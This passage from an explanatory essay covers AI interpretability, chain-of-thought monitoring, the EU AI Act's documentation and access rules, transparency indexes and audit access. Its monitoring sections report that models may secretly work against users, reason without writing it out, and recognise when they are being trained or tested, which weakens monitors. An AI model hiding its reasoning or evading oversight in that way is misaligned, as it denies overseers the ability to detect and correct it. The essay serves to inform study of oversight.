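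This reply works for repairs, but verification depends on how a model handles inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose one explanation of a chat model is that it refuses requests when it represents them as harmful, and another is that it refuses when it represents words that usually appear in harmful requests. Both could fit every test so far but predict different responses to a dangerous request in innocent language, which is the case an inspector cares about. If two explanations guarantee the same behaviour on every input, it doesn't matter much which is correct. Yip and colleagues proved a guarantee covering untested inputs for one layer of a clock-arithmetic network, but OpenAI's studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain no comparable guarantee.

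### Reading models in late 2026

The largest interpretability groups have since become less interested in complete explanations. Neel Nanda, who deciphered the clock-arithmetic network, was working at Google DeepMind by 2025. That December, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. They now choose problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe and judge their progress by experiment.

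Anthropic's team made a similar announcement on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This had proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a fairly simple tool for this, estimates how small changes in the activations at a middle layer would affect the words the model eventually writes, and averages this over many texts. The result is a fixed table of numbers for each layer, which converts activations into a list of words. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" partway through the network,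 although the model only writes "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the activations into groups and largely discarding the groups that gave poor results. They published the code and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, so outsiders can try it.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations on models in use, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. To use invented numbers, suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day and its model secretly works against the user in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day along with the 90 real ones, and it would miss ten. Such a monitor could be very useful as one safeguard among several, but it would be a poor basis for declaring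 the model safe.

Developers want these tools more urgently now because an easier method, reading a model's written reasoning, is getting worse. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it. In the 2025 study, some of OpenAI's misaligned reasoning models wrote that they were playing a "bad boy". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. Models can solve problems without writing out the steps, which they do better as they improve at predicting text, and they can control what they write in their reasoning, which some later training can make them better at. The researchers called their measures of these abilities imperfect, but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their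 reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

OpenAI still has trouble explaining what its models do. Its chief scientist titled one section of his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind* "Intellect we don't fully understand" (Pachocki, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's staff "scrambled to understand" that summer how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. They presumably had the weights and the records of what the models had done. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, the interpretability company that had traced Olmo's compliance with harmful requests to its training data, and Sam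 Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times.

In November, OpenAI began letting a few outside organisations assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first to do so. They get closer access than ARC had in 2022, without OpenAI publishing a model's weights. The arrangement includes rules about conflicts of interest, which are needed because OpenAI had considered buying one of the assessors for more than $5 billion.

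## The EU AI Act: a law that requires the details OpenAI withheld

In March 2023, OpenAI chose which details to leave out of GPT-4's technical report. The EU AI Act now requires developers who offer similar models in the EU to document almost all of those details and give them to regulators on request. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Its rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them since 2 August 2026.

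### Who gets which details

The European Commission's current text of *Article 53* sets out the main duties. A developer must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also give a shorter set of documents to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. *Annex XI* lists what the technical documentation must contain, and *Annex XII* does the same for the companies' documents.

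| Withheld from GPT-4's report | Regulators, on request | Companies building on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and model size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware | Probably, as part of the computing resources | Only what they need to use the model | No |
| Training compute | Yes, with the training time | Not listed | No |
| Dataset construction | Yes, in detail | Type, origin and curation of the data | A summary |
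| Training method | Yes, with the reasons for key design choices | Not listed | No |

The regulators' file covers much of what GPT-4's critics wanted. In it, the developer must describe where the training data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it looked for biases in them. The developer must also give the model's known or estimated energy use, which would have partly answered Luccioni. The annex doesn't list the hours that human raters worked, the training data itself or the weights.

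But Schmidt, Falcon and Luccioni aren't regulators, so they would be entitled to read only the summary of training content. Officials must keep any trade secrets in the file confidential.

Even the companies that build on a model may not receive everything Annex XII lists for them. The list includes the number of parameters, but Article 53 also protects trade secrets in this documentation, and OpenAI treated GPT-4's size as a trade secret. A developer could therefore argue that Article 53 lets it withhold its model's size from these companies.

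Article 53 requires the public summary to be "sufficiently detailed" and leaves the specifics to a template from the AI Office. The summary's usefulness depends largely on those specifics. Authors could connect their books with LLaMA because Meta's paper named Books3, but the Llama 2 paper described its data too vaguely for them to do the same. Even a good summary wouldn't have settled whether GPT-4 had memorised its tests, because checking for exam questions requires searching the dataset itself.

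Developers who release a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the files for regulators or other companies, unless the model poses "systemic risk". They still have to publish the summary. Published weights can reasonably replace documentation of a model's size, but they are a poor substitute for records of its training.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers also face fines if they give the AI Office incomplete or misleading information. This is an advantage over a voluntary report, though the office still has to find out that the information is wrong.

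### The compute threshold

The Act places the most capable models in a category called "systemic risk". *EU AI Act*, an online summary of these rules, puts the threshold at 10^25 operations of training compute, about half of what the leaked figures imply for GPT-4. The Act's criteria for this category also include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, and the kinds of input and output a model handles, according to Springlex's *Annex XIII*.

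OpenAI refused to publish most of these facts about GPT-4. A regulator enforcing a law like this one would have needed them to work out which rules applied to the model, so they are worth having even though they don't show how it works. But they are only a rough guide to danger, since two versions of GPT-4 that were presumably the same size behaved very differently.

### What the law asks for instead of an explanation

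Article 53 and its annexes don't require a developer to explain what its network computes. The closest requirement is in Annex XI, under which developers must describe "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". If "parameters" means weights, no developer of a large model could say what most of them are for. A developer can more easily describe the main design choices instead, and "as applicable" leaves room for that.

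Annex XI also requires developers of systemic-risk models to explain, where applicable, how "software components build or feed into each other". This covers components such as a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. A developer could describe every such component without knowing why the network gives a particular answer.

The lawmakers were probably right not to require developers to explain their models. OpenAI's own studies explained only parts of its models, so a strict requirement would have kept every leading model off the market. A loose one would have encouraged developers to write confident explanations that nobody could check.

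Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that governments have generally turned to documentation, audits and incident reports because even people with a model's weights may not be able to trace the causes of its outputs. Tran compares this to the regulation of medicines, where the authorities required clinical trials, approved drugs in phases and watched for harm afterwards, but never insisted on knowing exactly how a drug works.

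The comparison with drug trials is helpful up to a point. Bowman warned that capable models are getting better at recognising the circumstances of their training, which a drug can't do. Some users also search every day for prompts that will make a language model do something terrible, while patients don't usually search for harmful combinations of pills. Trials therefore give better evidence about drugs than tests of the same size give about models.

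The Act nevertheless relies on tests. *Article 55*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, sets extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which OpenAI called red teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Their file for regulators has to describe the tests, the results and the measures they took to align the model. OpenAI did a good deal of this voluntarily for GPT-4, so the Act would probably have changed how much OpenAI told regulators more than how it tested the model.

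The phrase "state of the art", which resembles the OECD wording that CAIDP quoted in 2023, lets the duty expand as research improves. If interpretability became reliable enough to be a standard tool, regulators could argue, without any amendment to the Act, that developers had to use it. Even ordinary safety benchmarks for risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control are "still in development", according to researchers at the JRC, the Commission's research centre.

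### The Transparency Index

Because the Act gives the public so little information, outsiders still depend on what companies choose to publish about most models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored these disclosures since October 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first edition, which graded ten companies on 100 aspects of how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. A company gets one point for each aspect on which it has published enough information.

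Meta scored highest in the 2023 index, with 54 points for Llama 2. OpenAI received 48 for GPT-4, and the average was 37. By this measure, GPT-4 was more transparent than most of its competitors, though critics had attacked it for secrecy. The index covers far more than the details missing from the technical report, including usage policies and risk testing, which OpenAI had written about at length.

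The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025 and graded 13 companies. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. OpenAI, graded on its o3 model, fell from 49 to 35. Meta, graded on Llama 4, fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

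These figures exaggerate the decline, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged and made several stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of training. But some companies did become more secretive. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

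OpenAI scored zero for o3 on compute, training data properties and basic model information, largely the same subjects it had declined to discuss for GPT-4. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI also scored zero on basic model information, so withholding it, as OpenAI did in March 2023, had become fairly common. OpenAI scored much higher than Meta on risks (60% to 20%) and on safeguards in the model (80% to 0%). The two companies had differed in much the same way in early 2023.

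None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders still can't tell how much of a high exam score comes from memorization. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests.

IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history. It was the only company to give outsiders access to its training data and enough detail to replicate it. The score measures how much a company discloses. None of the 100 items covers whether a company can explain what its model computes, so a company could score 100 without being able to do so.

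Publishing weights doesn't guarantee a good score either. It earns one point, and three of the best-known developers of open-weight models, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half.

*MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, compares models with the EU's rules more directly. It graded 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the Act's documentation requirements. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers had the Act in mind, scored 38. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, scored 31, the same as several models from Google and Meta. OpenAI seems willing to publish this kind of information about a model it is giving away, which fits Sutskever's remark that competition was the main reason for withholding it for GPT-4.

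Wan and colleagues completed the 2025 index before the Commission could fine anyone, and they thought the Act had so far done little to change what companies published. They thought disclosure might improve because the EU's code of practice for these models encourages developers to consider publishing some of the documentation they prepare under the Act, and because developers must publish a summary of their training data.

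### Three kinds of access for auditors

A developer's documents contain only what the developer knows and is willing to write down, so an auditor also needs to examine the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. "Black-box" access lets them send prompts and read the outputs. "White-box" access gives them the weights and activations, and lets them fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access gives them its development records, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

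Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chat model will help with a dangerous request if the user words it cleverly. If she has only the outputs, she has to try one wording after another. If she has the weights, she can calculate which changes to the wording make a harmful answer more likely, which is usually much faster. She can also fine-tune the model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that prompts fail to bring out. ARC couldn't fine-tune GPT-4. If she has the development records, she can look up which dangerous requests the developer trained the model to refuse and concentrate on those the developer left out.

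None of these replaces the others, because an auditor can't run prompts with only the records or check the training data for copied exam questions with only the weights.

Casper and colleagues argue that tests of outputs can mislead. The results depend on which prompts the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the prompts can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A model could also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while reasoning in a biased way. They note that the publicly known outside audits of leading models had mainly relied on outputs.

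*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least output access, mainly because it gives direct evidence about the system itself. If a model gives a harmful answer, nobody can dispute that the model produced it. Objectionable material in the training data is less conclusive evidence, because later training may have removed its effects.

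Output tests also let the developer keep its trade secrets. Auditors can use the same test on very different models and repeat it after each update with little extra work.

Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Suppose an auditor presumes that a hiring model treats men and women alike. She gives it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and in 100 pairs it recommends one applicant and rejects the other. An unbiased model should favour the man in about 50 of those pairs. If this model favours the man in 65, she can reject the presumption with some confidence, because an unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, in only about one audit in 280.

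If the law presumes that a model is safe, the auditor has to find a fault, and the model passes if she doesn't, even if she hardly looked. If the law presumes that the model is unsafe, the developer has to prove that it is safe, and safe answers to ordinary prompts wouldn't show how it responds to unusual ones.

Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that output access isn't always sufficient, since outputs can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues never propose doing without output access. They disagree about how often auditors need more. Cen and Alur think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system.

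They are probably right about the hiring model, where the auditor can say in advance what a fair answer looks like and what sort of applications will arrive. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on the 2023 question of whether a model like GPT-4 would behave well in situations nobody had tested. White-box access wouldn't settle that question, since auditors who had the weights of five models still misjudged most of them, but it allows searches that prompting can't match.

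### What the EU can demand to see

The Act provides for all three kinds of access, but only for the Commission and the experts it appoints. The AI Office can obtain development records by requesting the documentation. Under *Article 92*, it can examine a model directly only if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if it is investigating systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

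*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lists what the European Commission may then request, including source code, the weights, the computers that run the model, and permission to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running. That permission appears to cover the sort of experiment that Wu and colleagues did on Alpaca, when they swapped activations between two runs. The Commission can also request every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which would put it in the same position as OpenAI's researchers.

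Some of the rules address problems that Casper and colleagues raised. The Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to train the model to pass their tests. When appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership or contracts with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it could count against organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which have gained experience with OpenAI's models by working with OpenAI.

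In urgent cases, the Commission can also order a developer to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, which is roughly what CAIDP asked the FTC to do with GPT-4 in 2023. There must be a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A developer could break the Act by failing to test its model or refusing to hand over the records, but not merely by being unable to explain how the model works.
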